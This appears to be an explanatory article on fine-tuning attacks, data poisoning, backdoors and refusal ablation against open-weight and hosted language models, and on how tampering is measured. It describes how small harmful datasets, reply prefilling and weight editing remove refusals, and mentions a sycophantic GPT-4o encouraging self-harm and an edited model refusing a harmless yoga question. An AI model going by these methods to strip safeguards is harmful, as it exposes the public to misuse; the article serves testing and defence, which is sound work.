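# Data poisoning and fine-tuning attacks on open-weight and commercial language models: how vulnerability differs and how it is tested

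## Fine-tuning, poisoned data and why safety training can be undone

Fine-tuning attacks and data poisoning both change a language model's behaviour by changing what it learns from. In a fine-tuning attack, someone trains a finished model further, either to remove its safeguards or to give it behaviour its developer did not want. In data poisoning, someone places harmful or misleading examples in data that a model will be trained on. Both matter because developers rely largely on training to make models refuse dangerous requests, and later training can undo earlier training.

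A model's vulnerability depends partly on how its developer releases it. Anyone can download an open-weight model, such as one of Meta's Llama models, and run or alter it on their own machines. A commercial model usually stays on its developer's servers, but some developers offer hosted fine-tuning, in which the customer uploads examples and the provider trains a changed copy and serves it without handing over the weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, notes that nobody can recall open-weight models after release and that their safeguards are easier to remove. It is not obvious, though, that safeguards are harder to remove through hosted fine-tuning.

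### What training puts in and what fine-tuning changes

A language model is a neural network, made of layers of simple units that pass numbers to one another. Each connection between units has a strength, called its weight, and a modern model has billions of weights. The network takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every possible next token from the tokens so far. The numbers passed between layers, called activations, change with every input, but the weights stay the same until someone changes them.

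Developers build a chatbot in stages. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token across an enormous body of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly whenever the prediction is off. This produces a base model, which continues text fluently but has no particular tendency to refuse requests. The developer then trains it on demonstrations of good answers (supervised fine-tuning) and usually also with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which the model produces answers and the training makes the preferred ones more likely. The model learns to refuse requests in this later stage. Many hosted services also run separate filters, but the model's own refusal behavior depends on the same weights that hold its knowledge of grammar and chemistry.

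Fine-tuning by a customer or an attacker continues the same training procedure. Given pairs of a request *x* and a desired reply *y*, it adjusts the weights to reduce the sum of −log *p*(*y* | *x*), which makes the desired replies more probable. The standard objective has no term for preserving the model's earlier behavior, so old refusals persist only to the extent that the new examples happen not to change them.

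Updating every weight of a large model takes a lot of memory, so people often use LoRA (low-rank adaptation) instead. It leaves an original weight matrix W fixed and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to it:

W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16,777,216 weights. With a rank of 8, the setting in *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023), B is 4,096 by 8 and A is 8 by 4,096. The trainer then adjusts 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% of the original count. *LoRA* (2021), which introduced the method, reports that on GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, it trains 10,000 times fewer parameters than full fine-tuning and uses a third of the memory. This saving helps small companies adapt models, but it also helps attackers with small budgets.

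### Four things that go by the same name

Writers on this subject sometimes say "fine-tuning risk" or "poisoning" for events that have little in common.

- **Harmful fine-tuning.** The model's own user trains it on examples chosen to break its safeguards. Attacker and trainer are the same person.
- **Accidental damage.** A user trains the model on ordinary data, say customer-service transcripts, and it refuses less afterwards. There is no attacker, and quite possibly nobody notices.
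- **Poisoning of someone else's data.** The attacker plants examples where another party will collect them, and the victim runs the training. The aim is often a backdoor, behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger.
- **Direct editing.** Someone who holds the weights changes them by calculation, or alters the activations while the model runs, with no ordinary training at all.

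NIST, the United States standards institute, likewise lists poisoning and misuse as separate classes of attack on generative AI. The categories can overlap, since a malicious user can plant a backdoor in their own model and then offer it to others, but they call for different tests. Data screening, a provider's automatic check of uploaded examples, can detect the first case but not the second, where the examples contain nothing harmful. In the third case, the victim needs to do the checking. The fourth case requires access to the model's internals, which a hosted service does not give. "Tampering" covers any change to weights or activations that weakens safeguards, intentionally or not.

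### The experiment that began the comparison

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned one open-weight model and one commercial model on small datasets. They trained the open-weight model, Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, themselves and updated all its weights. The commercial model was GPT-3.5 Turbo, which then powered the free version of ChatGPT. They could fine-tune it only through OpenAI's hosted service, where the one setting they controlled was the number of passes through the data. Newer models have long since replaced both, so the figures below are not direct evidence about current models.

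The researchers wrote 330 harmful test requests, 30 in each of 11 categories that Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies prohibit, and kept them separate from the harmful training examples. GPT-4 graded the harmfulness of every reply from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate is the share of replies with the worst grade. Each before-and-after comparison used the same system prompt (the standing instructions placed ahead of a conversation), but the prompt differed between datasets, so the starting rates differ too.

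| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before → after | Llama-2-7b-Chat, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 openly harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 50 openly harmful examples | 1.8% → 87.0% | 0.3% → 80.3% |
| 100 openly harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| 10 examples rewarding obedience, none openly harmful (highest rate reached) | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 72.1% |
| Alpaca (harmless instructions) | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
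| Dolly (harmless instructions) | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |
| LLaVA-Instruct (harmless, with images) | not applicable | 0% → 18.8% |

Fine-tuning on ten harmful examples cost less than $0.20 at OpenAI and took five weight updates on Llama. Qi and colleagues contrast the ten examples with the thousands or millions used in the original safety training.

Ten examples cannot have taught either model much about the 11 categories. Henderson, Qi and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-tuning*, a policy brief on the same experiments, that the training broadly removed the guardrails over bad behaviour the models already had, rather than adding new bad behaviour. This explanation fits the results well, and it means that a test limited to the topics in the training data would miss most of the damage.

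Fine-tuning on the harmless datasets weakened safety less, but still enough to matter to a company that only meant to improve its product. The losses varied by category, with malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning consistently among the weaker categories in both models. Using more aggressive training settings than Meta's guidelines recommend generally made the losses worse for Llama, while more passes through the data did not reliably do so.

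The table is weak evidence that the hosted model was the more fragile of the two. The obedience row shows the highest rate each model reached, and after only three passes the order was reversed, with 7.3% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 54.2% for Llama. The models and training procedures also differed, and the experiment used only one version of each model. It does show that hiding the weights gave GPT-3.5 Turbo no visible protection. Henderson and colleagues went on to argue that breaking safeguards was as easy and cheap for closed models as for open ones, and that policymakers should therefore worry less about the distinction. They allowed that closed models might be easier to defend in the future, although this would reduce privacy because the provider would be inspecting its customers' data.

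That allowance matters because a provider can change a hosted service after a test, but a developer cannot change the copies of a model that people have already downloaded. The researchers told OpenAI of their results before publishing. OpenAI may also end its fine-tuning service. Its *Deprecations* page lists a May 7, 2026 notice to customers about self-serve fine-tuning, which users on the company's forum discuss under the title *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*.

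### Refusal in the first few tokens

Why should ten examples be enough? One explanation is that safety training mostly changes how a reply begins. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, called this shallow safety alignment. The idea is easiest to see in the arithmetic. Write *h* for a harmful reply to a request *x*, and *h*₁ for its first token. Then

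*p*(*h* | *x*) = *p*(*h*₁ | *x*) × *p*(rest of *h* | *x*, *h*₁)

Training can reduce the probability of a harmful reply to nearly zero by lowering only the probability of its first token. The probability of the rest of the reply, given that token, may stay close to one, in which case the model will continue the harmful reply if anything gets it past the first token.

Several observations suggest that this is roughly what happened in the Llama-2 and Gemma models of the time (Gemma is Google's open-weight family). Llama-2-7B-Chat began its replies to 96.1% of the 330 harmful requests with one of two stock phrases of refusal or apology. When the researchers forced a base model, which has had no safety training, to begin with a refusal phrase, it mostly went on to refuse. The most effective phrase cut the harmful share of the Llama base model's replies from 68.6% to 2.1%. So safety training needs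 to teach a model little more than how to begin a refusal. In harmful replies, the next-token probabilities of the trained and base models differed mainly in the first few tokens. When given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, Llama-2-7B-Chat produced harmful output in 42.1% of cases.

When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the same chat model on 100 harmful examples, the largest corrections were to the opening tokens. The rate of harmful replies rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

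This alone does not show that the early tokens are the cause, so the team changed the training objective to strongly resist any shift in the probabilities of the first five tokens while leaving the later ones fairly free. After training on the same kind of harmful data, the share of harmful answers was 4.6% for Llama instead of 88.9%, and 1.9% for Gemma instead of 81.6%. The models still learned harmless tasks about as well, with a modest loss on mathematics for Llama (37.4% of answers right against 41.7%). The result is good evidence for the explanation, and the method may be a useful defence for a provider who runs the training. It does not stop an attacker who has downloaded the weights, because they can train with any objective they choose.

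In a second intervention, the researchers trained Llama to return to a refusal after beginning a harmful reply. Attacks that supplied the first five tokens of a harmful reply then succeeded only 2.8% of the time, and harmless fine-tuning did less damage than before. Fine-tuning on harmful data still undid the safety training, though less thoroughly in several cases. This suggests that shallowness does not fully explain the vulnerability.

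Later work has tried to explain why safety training mainly affects the start of a reply. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) traces this to a training signal that fades after the early tokens, and *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) derives a similar result mathematically, under assumptions about how a base model continues harmful text. This shallowness does not seem inevitable, however. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), a staged training method suppressed unsafe tokens at positions 20 to 100 of the reply 2.7 times as strongly as a standard method, averaged over three models.

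### A direction for refusal

The other explanation concerns the network's internal activations. At any point in the network, these form a long list of numbers, which can be pictured as a position in a space with thousands of dimensions. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) calculated the average positions for harmful and harmless requests, and treated the difference between them as a candidate "refusal direction". They did this in 13 open-weight chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion weights.

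They then tested the effects of removing the direction from the activations and of adding it. On a set of 100 harmful requests, removing it made the models comply with requests they had previously refused. Adding it made them refuse harmless requests. For example, Gemma 7B declined to list three health benefits of yoga on the ground that yoga could be dangerous. The two results together are persuasive because a direction that was merely correlated with refusal would not be expected to cause refusal when added.

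Refusal ablation, also called abliteration, makes the same removal permanent by writing it into the weights. It requires neither ordinary training nor examples of harmful answers. Arditi and colleagues estimated the computing cost at under $5 for a model with 70 billion weights. General ability barely changed. The edited Llama-3 70B scored 79.8 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 79.9 before. However, scores fell consistently on TruthfulQA, whose questions come close to subjects that models refuse.

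How well the edit works depends on how one tests it. On 159 harmful requests from the HarmBench test set, Llama-2 7B complied 22.6% of the time with its default system prompt in place and 79.9% without it. Anyone who holds the weights can leave the prompt out, so the second figure is the one that matters for an open-weight model. (Qwen 7B scored in the seventies either way.)

The two explanations are compatible and plausibly describe the same mechanism. Arditi's team measured the direction just after the request and before the reply, which is where one would look for whatever determines the first token. But the experiments were separate, so the shared mechanism remains a guess.

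Describing refusal as a single direction has turned out to be too simple. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) reports cones of directions, with up to five dimensions, that control refusal in Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal and finds a distinct direction for each, along with a shared core. Zhao and colleagues, as summarised in *Minionese* (2026), distinguish refusing from recognising harm, since a model can still represent a request as harmful after an attack has suppressed the refusal. Attacking one direction is still enough to undo the safeguard, but these findings count against speaking of a single "safety switch". Arditi and colleagues also said that the direction they found might stand for "harm" or "danger" and that their result might not carry over to larger or proprietary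 models.

Some evidence suggests that safety behaviour depends on a small part of a model's weights. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) cites a result in which changing a particular 3% of a model's weights destroyed its safety behaviour, while changing a random 3% had almost no effect. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) cites another that ties safety in Llama models to 50 attention heads, the components that relate tokens to one another. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) notes that such findings hold for selected models and attacks, and do not show that safety as a whole is a filter added at the end.

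### Why harmless data does damage too

Accidental damage to safety training is harder to explain than the success of a deliberate attack, which trains the model against refusal. One possible explanation is that some harmless examples happen to move the weights in a direction opposed to safety training. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) tests whether leaving those examples out prevents the damage, by fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples at a time, sorted by how strongly they conflict with safety training. Choosing the least conflicting examples helped, lowering the harmful share of replies from 83.0% to 54.2% in one set-up, but the share stayed above 52% in every set-up. These results use the same benchmark of 330 requests that the 2023 experiment introduced.

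Ordinary drift during fine-tuning thus seems to be enough by itself to undo safety training. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) tracks the weights during harmless fine-tuning and finds that they move cumulatively towards an unsafe region, with some examples contributing more than others. The reason is not settled, but *RefusalGuard* (2026) sets out three possibilities: the activations for harmful requests may move out of the region that produces refusal, the region itself may change shape, or the new task may need some of the same directions that refusal uses. In all three cases, a customer has to test the model again after any fine-tuning, even if the data is harmless.

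## Who the attacker is and what access they have

Testing a model against deliberate attacks starts with deciding what the attacker can do. Someone with the weights on their own machine has many options that a customer uploading training examples to Google does not. If a test gives the attacker the wrong options, the model will look safer or more fragile than it is. Most cases involve one of four attackers: the weight holder, the hosted customer, the data planter or the distributor.

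### Four attackers

A weight holder has downloaded an open-weight model and trains or edits it privately. They need no account with the developer, and nobody checks their data. They can also trivially disable filters on the model's inputs and outputs, as *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out. The paper also argues that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a developer can only hope to make this laborious. If that is right, some attack will always succeed, and a test of open weights should measure how much work an attack takes.

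A hosted customer pays a provider to do the training. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* describes one such service. The customer picks a model, uploads examples and can adjust three main settings: the number of passes through the data, the size of the adapter (the added weights that the training adjusts) and a multiplier on the learning rate, which governs how far each update moves the weights. Google recommends leaving all three alone for a first job. Google sets the training objective, which is to reduce the difference between the model's predictions and the customer's labelled answers. OpenAI gave its customers less control in 2023, when Qi, Zeng and colleagues could set only the number of passes.

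Most customers who fine-tune hosted models mean no harm, and they have the same controls as the few who do. A test for accidental damage should use ordinary data and the recommended settings, while a test for attacks can use any data and settings the service permits. Google's service can run an evaluation designed by the customer when training ends, though Google labels this feature a preview. An honest customer could presumably use it to check that the model still refuses what it should.

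A data planter puts text where someone else may gather it for training, such as a public web page or a free dataset, and never handles the model directly. They usually do not know what other data or which settings the trainer will use, and they may not learn for months whether the attempt worked. They can also affect closed-weight models, because a company that never releases a model may still train on outside text. A hosted customer can also be a victim if they unknowingly download a poisoned dataset and upload it to a provider. If the provider's data screening catches the poisoned examples, it protects both the customer and the public.

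A distributor alters an open-weight model and publishes the result. Some distributors do this openly. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards, and that modified image models have become the most common tools for producing synthetic child sexual abuse material. In these cases one skilled person tampers with the model once, and everyone else only has to download it. Other distributors hide the change, for instance by publishing a useful model that contains a backdoor. Open-weight models often pass through many rounds of modification and redistribution, sometimes across several jurisdictions. Casper and colleagues argue that this makes it easier for a single actor to introduce harmful behaviour and harder to work out who is accountable for it.

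### What each attacker controls

The table shows what each attacker can choose or see, and what the defender can do about it. For the weight holder and the distributor, the defender is the original developer. For the hosted customer it is the provider, and for the data planter it is whoever trains on the planted data.

| | Weight holder | Hosted customer | Data planter | Distributor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
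| Training data | Any | Any that passes the provider's screening | Only the planted part | Any |
| Loss function (the quantity that training reduces) | Any | The provider's choice | The trainer's choice | Any |
| Learning rate | Any | At most a limited adjustment, such as Google's multiplier | The trainer's choice | Any |
| Activations | Can read and change them | No access | No access | Can read and change them before publishing |
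| Opening of the reply | Can write it for the model | Only if the provider's interface allows it | No direct control | Full control before publishing; the user has it afterwards |
| Number of attempts | Unlimited and private | As many as the customer pays for and the provider accepts | Few, with slow feedback | Unlimited before publishing |
| What the other side can see | Nothing | The data, the training job and later use of the model | The data, if they inspect it before training | The published copy, but little of its use |
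| What they can block | Nothing after release | The upload, the job, the tuned model, single replies or the whole account | Suspect examples and sources | Nothing directly; they can ask a hosting site to take the model down |
| What they can reverse | Nothing | They can withdraw or replace the tuned model | They can retrain or return to an earlier version, unless the weights are already public | Nothing, once others have copies |

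Some rows in the table determine whether a whole class of attack is possible. For example, a hosted customer cannot perform refusal ablation. If a provider's interface lets customers write the opening of the model's reply, they can attack the model without any fine-tuning. A test of the provider's fine-tuning service should keep this attack separate. Otherwise, the tester may attribute harmful output to fine-tuning when the original model would have produced it too.

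Testers should account for the number of attempts when they report results. An attacker who holds the weights can try dozens of settings and keep only the most harmful model, and nobody will know about the failures. For a fair test of open weights, testers should therefore report the most harmful model they found and how much effort they put into the search. A developer learns very little from one run with default settings. On a hosted service, each attempt costs money and gives the provider another upload to examine, and a run of rejected jobs may look suspicious. A tester who succeeds on the twentieth attempt should say so, because a real attacker might have lost the account by then.

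Open and hosted models differ most clearly in the "reverse" row. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and outside evaluators found that it had become excessively sycophantic and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's open-weight model, which was being downloaded more than three million times a month from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. OpenAI could stop distributing that model, which would make it harder to find, but could not undo the release.

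The table lists what a provider can do, which may be more than it actually does. Several of the tampering studies that Casper and colleagues cite used hosted fine-tuning, as did the 2023 attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo.

An attacker's access can also change after a test. Some developers release a model in stages, offering partial access first so that they can watch for unexpected uses and adjust their safeguards before publishing the weights. Once the weights are published, every customer of the hosted model can download them. Results from the hosted stage do not apply to attackers who have the weights, so the developer needs a new test that includes the wider range of attacks available to them.

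### Companies that host training of open-weight models

Google also offers fine-tuning for open-weight models. Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models* covers Llama 3.1 and other models, and customers can choose between LoRA and full fine-tuning. A separate *End-to-end guide* explains how to fine-tune the 31-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4 on clusters that Google manages.

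A company that hosts fine-tuning of an open-weight model can screen its customers' data, refuse their jobs and close their accounts, much as it can for a proprietary model. It cannot stop anyone from training the same weights on their own machines or another company's. Screening is still of some use, because full fine-tuning of a model with 31 billion weights takes hardware that few individuals own. An attacker may well have to rent that hardware, and a careful host can at least refuse to provide it. But screening is part of the service, so testing it does not measure how vulnerable the model itself is.

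The experiment on the first few tokens of a reply shows how much control over the training objective can matter. After training on harmful data, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful answers 4.6% of the time with the objective that protected the opening tokens, and 88.9% of the time with the standard one. If a company hosts training of this model and applies the protective objective to every job, its customers cannot change the objective, so 4.6% is the relevant figure for them. It is not a ceiling, because a customer might find data that does more damage. Someone who holds the weights would use the standard objective and could expect something like 88.9%.

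So the company could fairly say, based on that test, that its service resists harmful fine-tuning, but it would be badly misleading to say the same of Llama itself.

### Which commercial models customers can fine-tune now

OpenAI opened self-serve fine-tuning for GPT-3.5 in August 2023 and later reported that thousands of organisations had used the service to train hundreds of thousands of models. It is now closing the service in stages. OpenAI also retires tuned models together with their base models, so the service will in practice end sooner than the timetable for training jobs suggests.

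| Date | Change at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| May 7, 2026 | Organisations that had never run fine-tuning could no longer start |
| July 2, 2026 | Organisations that had not used a tuned model in the past 60 days lost access to new training |
| October 23, 2026 | Shutdown date for tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4.1 nano and o4-mini |
| January 6, 2027 | The remaining customers lose access to new training |
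| January 14, 2027 | Shutdown date for GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, and for their tuned versions |

By early December 2026, only established and recently active customers could still fine-tune models at OpenAI, and they had few to choose from. Users in the forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* wrote in May that the service offered only the GPT-4.1 models for supervised fine-tuning and o4-mini for reinforcement learning. TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026) confirms that o4-mini has since been shut down, and GPT-4.1 nano had the same shutdown date. If the users were right, that leaves GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini. A model trained in the first days of January will run for little more than a week unless OpenAI agrees to a dedicated arrangement, which it says may sometimes extend access to a retired model.

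According to a reply to a customer's question, reposted on longform.social, OpenAI's public documentation did not list the GPT-5 family as available for fine-tuning, even though OpenAI recommends those models as replacements for tuned ones. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) concludes that customers with tuned models have no OpenAI base model left to retrain on. By December OpenAI was directing GPT-5 users to GPT-6.2 Sol, so the models still open to attack through hosted fine-tuning were some way behind those that most new customers use.

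OpenAI's public timetable gives no reason for ending fine-tuning, and neither do the parts of its email that a customer quoted in *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*. Tessl, a software company, says the email did explain the decision, by referring to OpenAI's newest models. OpenAI has not explained the January 14 shutdown. Digital Matters notes that the company gave three months' notice, although its policy promises at least six for generally available models, except where there are safety or compliance concerns. OpenAI has not said that the closure was a response to fine-tuning attacks, so it would be a mistake to read it as one.

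It is less clear which models Google lets customers tune, mainly among the newer ones. Google's instructions use Gemini 2.5 Flash as an example, and customers have been running tuned versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro in production. In spring 2026 one of these customers wrote in *When will supervised fine-tuning be available for Gemini 3.x models* that no 3-series model could yet be tuned. In June another customer asked for access to Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite in *Allowlist request*. This customer could see only 2.5 models in the tuning menu and understood that Google was restricting the newer one. That same month *Google Cloud opens supervised fine-tuning for Gemini 3.5 Flash and Pro* (StreamingMeme, 2026), a news aggregator's summary of Google's documentation, listed Gemini 3.5 Flash and 3.1 Flash-Lite as tunable alongside the 2.5 series. The list did not include 3.5 Pro, despite the headline. Google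 may have documented the newer models before opening them to every customer, which would reconcile these accounts, but that is a guess.

Google may also be retiring the older Gemini models. Customers have cited two shutdown dates for Gemini 2.5 Pro, June 17 and October 17, 2026. The customer who cited the October date, in *Supervised fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Pro endpoints*, was asking Google whether tuned versions would stop as well. Anyone planning a test should first confirm with Google the shutdown date and whether it applies to tuned versions.

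Microsoft sells OpenAI's models through its own platform, Foundry, so OpenAI's closure does not automatically end fine-tuning there. Microsoft also retires tuned models on a different schedule from their base models, whereas OpenAI retires both together. *OpenAI API Changes & Updates*, a tracker, reported in April 2026 that Microsoft would retire the base versions of GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano on October 14. Tuned copies may have outlasted them, but it is uncertain whether Foundry still accepts new training jobs, and for which models. There is even less evidence on Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's equivalent platform. StreamingMeme mentions in passing that Amazon offers fine-tuning for text models such as Anthropic's Claude Haiku, without giving a version.

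Retirements like these make hosted results hard to check. Anyone can still download Llama-2-7b-Chat and repeat that half of the 2023 experiment, but no one can repeat the GPT-3.5 Turbo half, because OpenAI has shut down both the model and its fine-tuning. Since May, outside laboratories that had never used OpenAI's fine-tuning have also been unable to check results on its newer models. A team testing a hosted service should therefore record the exact model version and the date of every job, and keep the model's replies as well as the scores, because later researchers may have nothing else to examine.

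## Measuring harm and lost ability after an attack

The simplest way to score a model after an attack is to count how often it refuses. But an attack can damage a model's abilities as well as its safeguards, so the model may agree to every harmful request and then produce repetition, vague generalities or invented facts. Judged only by its refusals, it would seem as dangerous as a model that answers fully.

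Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, found this mistake in research on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards without changing its weights. An earlier paper had claimed a 43% success rate against GPT-4 from translating harmful requests into Scots Gaelic. When Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce this, GPT-4's full replies were mostly vacuous or incoherent. They also ran 37 jailbreaks on Dolphin, a version of the open-weight model Mixtral whose makers had trained away its safeguards. Dolphin would answer harmful requests without a jailbreak, so any difference in its answers had to come from ability. The jailbreaks that best overcame refusal in other models tended to get the worst answers from Dolphin. They also tended to lower GPT-4o's scores on harmless exam questions.

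### Attack success rate and the StrongREJECT score

The attack success rate is the share of attempted requests on which an attack succeeded. Some researchers count any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success, and others count replies that a judge grades above some threshold. The harmfulness rate in the 2023 experiment on Llama-2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo is an attack success rate that counts only replies given the worst grade.

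The measured success rate also depends on how many replies the tester collects per request. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of giving a harmful reply each time. If the tester asks once, the expected success rate is 10%. If the tester asks ten times and counts the request as a success when any reply is harmful, the expected rate is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. A success rate means little unless the tester states the number of replies per request and how successes were counted.

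The StrongREJECT score measures how useful the reply would be to someone who wanted the harm. A judge, usually another language model, decides whether the reply refuses (1 for yes, 0 for no) and rates how specific and how convincing it is, each from 1 to 5. The two ratings are then rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

A judge might rate a reply that does not refuse and gives relevant details, some of them doubtful, 4 for specificity and 3 for convincingness. Subtracting 1 from each rating and dividing by 4 gives 0.75 and 0.5, so the score is 1 × (0.75 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.625. A refusal scores 0. A reply that agrees to help but then rambles, and is rated 1 on both, also scores 0, although it would count as a successful attack if only refusals were counted as failures.

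Models with the same average score can still behave differently. One that averages 0.5 might answer half the requests perfectly and refuse the rest, while another might give mediocre answers to all of them. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of attacks on open-weight models, therefore also reports the score's three parts separately. After malicious tampering, the smallest Qwen3 base model averaged 0.76 and the 8-billion-parameter one averaged 0.84. They refused about equally often, so the smaller model scored lower mostly because its answers were worse.

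The StrongREJECT test set has 313 requests in six categories. Souly and colleagues chose questions that a person with internet access could answer within an hour, which makes the replies easier to grade. A high score is therefore evidence that a model has lost its safeguards and is reasonably competent, but it is little evidence of whether the model can help with expert-level harm. Measuring that requires direct tests of dangerous abilities.

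### How far to trust an automatic judge

Souly and colleagues checked automatic judges against people. Five paid labellers rated 1,361 replies from four models, including Dolphin, and the median rating for each reply was treated as correct. The table shows six of the nine judges. Bias is the judge's score minus the human one, and average error ignores the sign of that difference. The rank correlation shows how closely a judge's ranking of the jailbreaks by their effect on GPT-3.5 Turbo matched the human ranking, from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse.

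| Judge | Bias | Average error, all replies | Average error, replies that people rated above 0 | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | +0.484 | 0.580 | 0.372 | −0.394 |
| GPT-4 Judge | +0.208 | 0.262 | 0.212 | 0.157 |
| OpenAI's moderation filter | −0.161 | 0.197 | 0.761 | −0.103 |
| HarmBench classifier | +0.013 | 0.090 | 0.239 | 0.819 |
| StrongREJECT, small fine-tuned judge | −0.023 | 0.084 | 0.244 | 0.900 |
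| StrongREJECT, larger model with written instructions | +0.012 | 0.077 | 0.196 | 0.846 |

Searching for refusal phrases overrated the harm in replies by almost half the scale and ranked some jailbreaks in the wrong order. StrongREJECT was far more accurate, but much of its advantage came from replies that people had rated completely harmless. On the remaining replies, its better version had an average error of 0.196, close to the 0.212 of GPT-4 Judge, the grading method from the 2023 experiment. A successful fine-tuning attack produces mostly harmful replies, so StrongREJECT's error in testing for one will probably be closer to 0.196 than to its lower average across all replies.

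*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected human labels for 6,642 replies from four open-weight models, which were prompted in five ways, four of them jailbreak methods. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, four widely used automated judges, including the HarmBench classifier, were only slightly more accurate than a coin flip. Combining judges did not solve the problem, because on some requests they agreed almost unanimously and were wrong.

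That result applies to a difficult set of replies. The researchers labelled only replies that StrongREJECT's small judge had already scored above 0.5, which excluded most plain refusals, and they tested no tampered models. Their labellers rated compliance, whether or not the content was accurate. Even so, the results are awkward for StrongREJECT. People rated 1,437 of the flagged replies harmful and 5,205 harmless, so the judge's flag was right about 22% of the time. (The paper prints the percentages the other way round, but it also says that labels became rarer towards the harmful end of the scale, which fits the counts.)

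Judge errors distort results more when testers search for the strongest attack. One jailbreak method makes up to 10,000 attempts per request, and each attempt is another chance for the judge to mistake a harmless reply for a harmful one. In one comparison, this method had the highest reported success rate but the lowest after correction for false alarms. Trying many fine-tuning configurations and keeping the one with the highest score carries a similar risk, because it may be the one the judge overrates most.

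A tester can correct for judge error by having people read a random sample of both flagged and unflagged replies:

true rate = (flagged share × harmful share of flagged) + (unflagged share × harmful share of unflagged)

If the judge flags 80% of replies, and readers find that 75% of the flagged sample and 10% of the unflagged sample are harmful, the corrected rate is 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 62%. *A Coin Flip for Safety* corrects only for false alarms, which would give 60% here. The sample should include every category of harm, because judges are not equally good at all of them. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that judges are better at recognising explicit harm, such as violence, than unsafe advice in regulated fields, such as finance.

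Comparisons between papers also require the same version of the judge. Hossain and colleagues scored the same malicious attacks on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with two StrongREJECT judges, and the average was 0.85 with the larger judge and 0.76 with the small one. Their main patterns held with both, but a reader who compared 0.85 from one paper with 0.76 from another might mistake a difference between judges for a difference in safety.

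### The utility bound

StrongREJECT gives low marks to useless replies, but a model that has lost much of its general ability can still write plausible answers to the benchmark's 313 requests. Hossain and colleagues therefore add a utility bound, the largest loss of general ability at which an attack still counts as successful. They measure ability on 560 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test that covers 14 subjects and has ten options per question. For each model and fine-tuning attack, they try 40 training configurations and discard any that lowers the MMLU-Pro score by more than 10% of its value before the attack. They report the highest StrongREJECT score among the remaining configurations.

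The limit is relative, so a model that scores 50% on MMLU-Pro before the attack must score at least 45% after it.

| Invented configuration | StrongREJECT score | MMLU-Pro after attack | Relative loss | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.93 | 21% | 58% | Discard |
| B | 0.88 | 44% | 12% | Discard |
| C | 0.86 | 46% | 8% | Keep, and report 0.86 |
| D | 0.71 | 49% | 2% | Keep |

Configuration A looks the most harmful, but it cuts the model's score by more than half. This also happens with real models. When Hossain and colleagues dropped the bound and maximised only StrongREJECT, full fine-tuning lowered Qwen3-8B's MMLU-Pro score from 59% to 18%, not far above the 10% expected from random guessing.

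Configuration B shows how arbitrary the limit can be. With 560 questions, a score near 45% has a margin of error of about four percentage points either way at 95% confidence, which is nearly the whole five-point allowance. Asking the same questions before and after the attack reduces the error in the difference, but a configuration this close to the limit could easily fall on the other side in a second test. The limit also matters less for some attacks, because not all attackers need a capable model. Someone mass-producing abusive messages might accept B or even A, and Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that not every attack may need to preserve ability. They also report results for a 20% limit and for no limit, so readers can choose the case that matches their concern.

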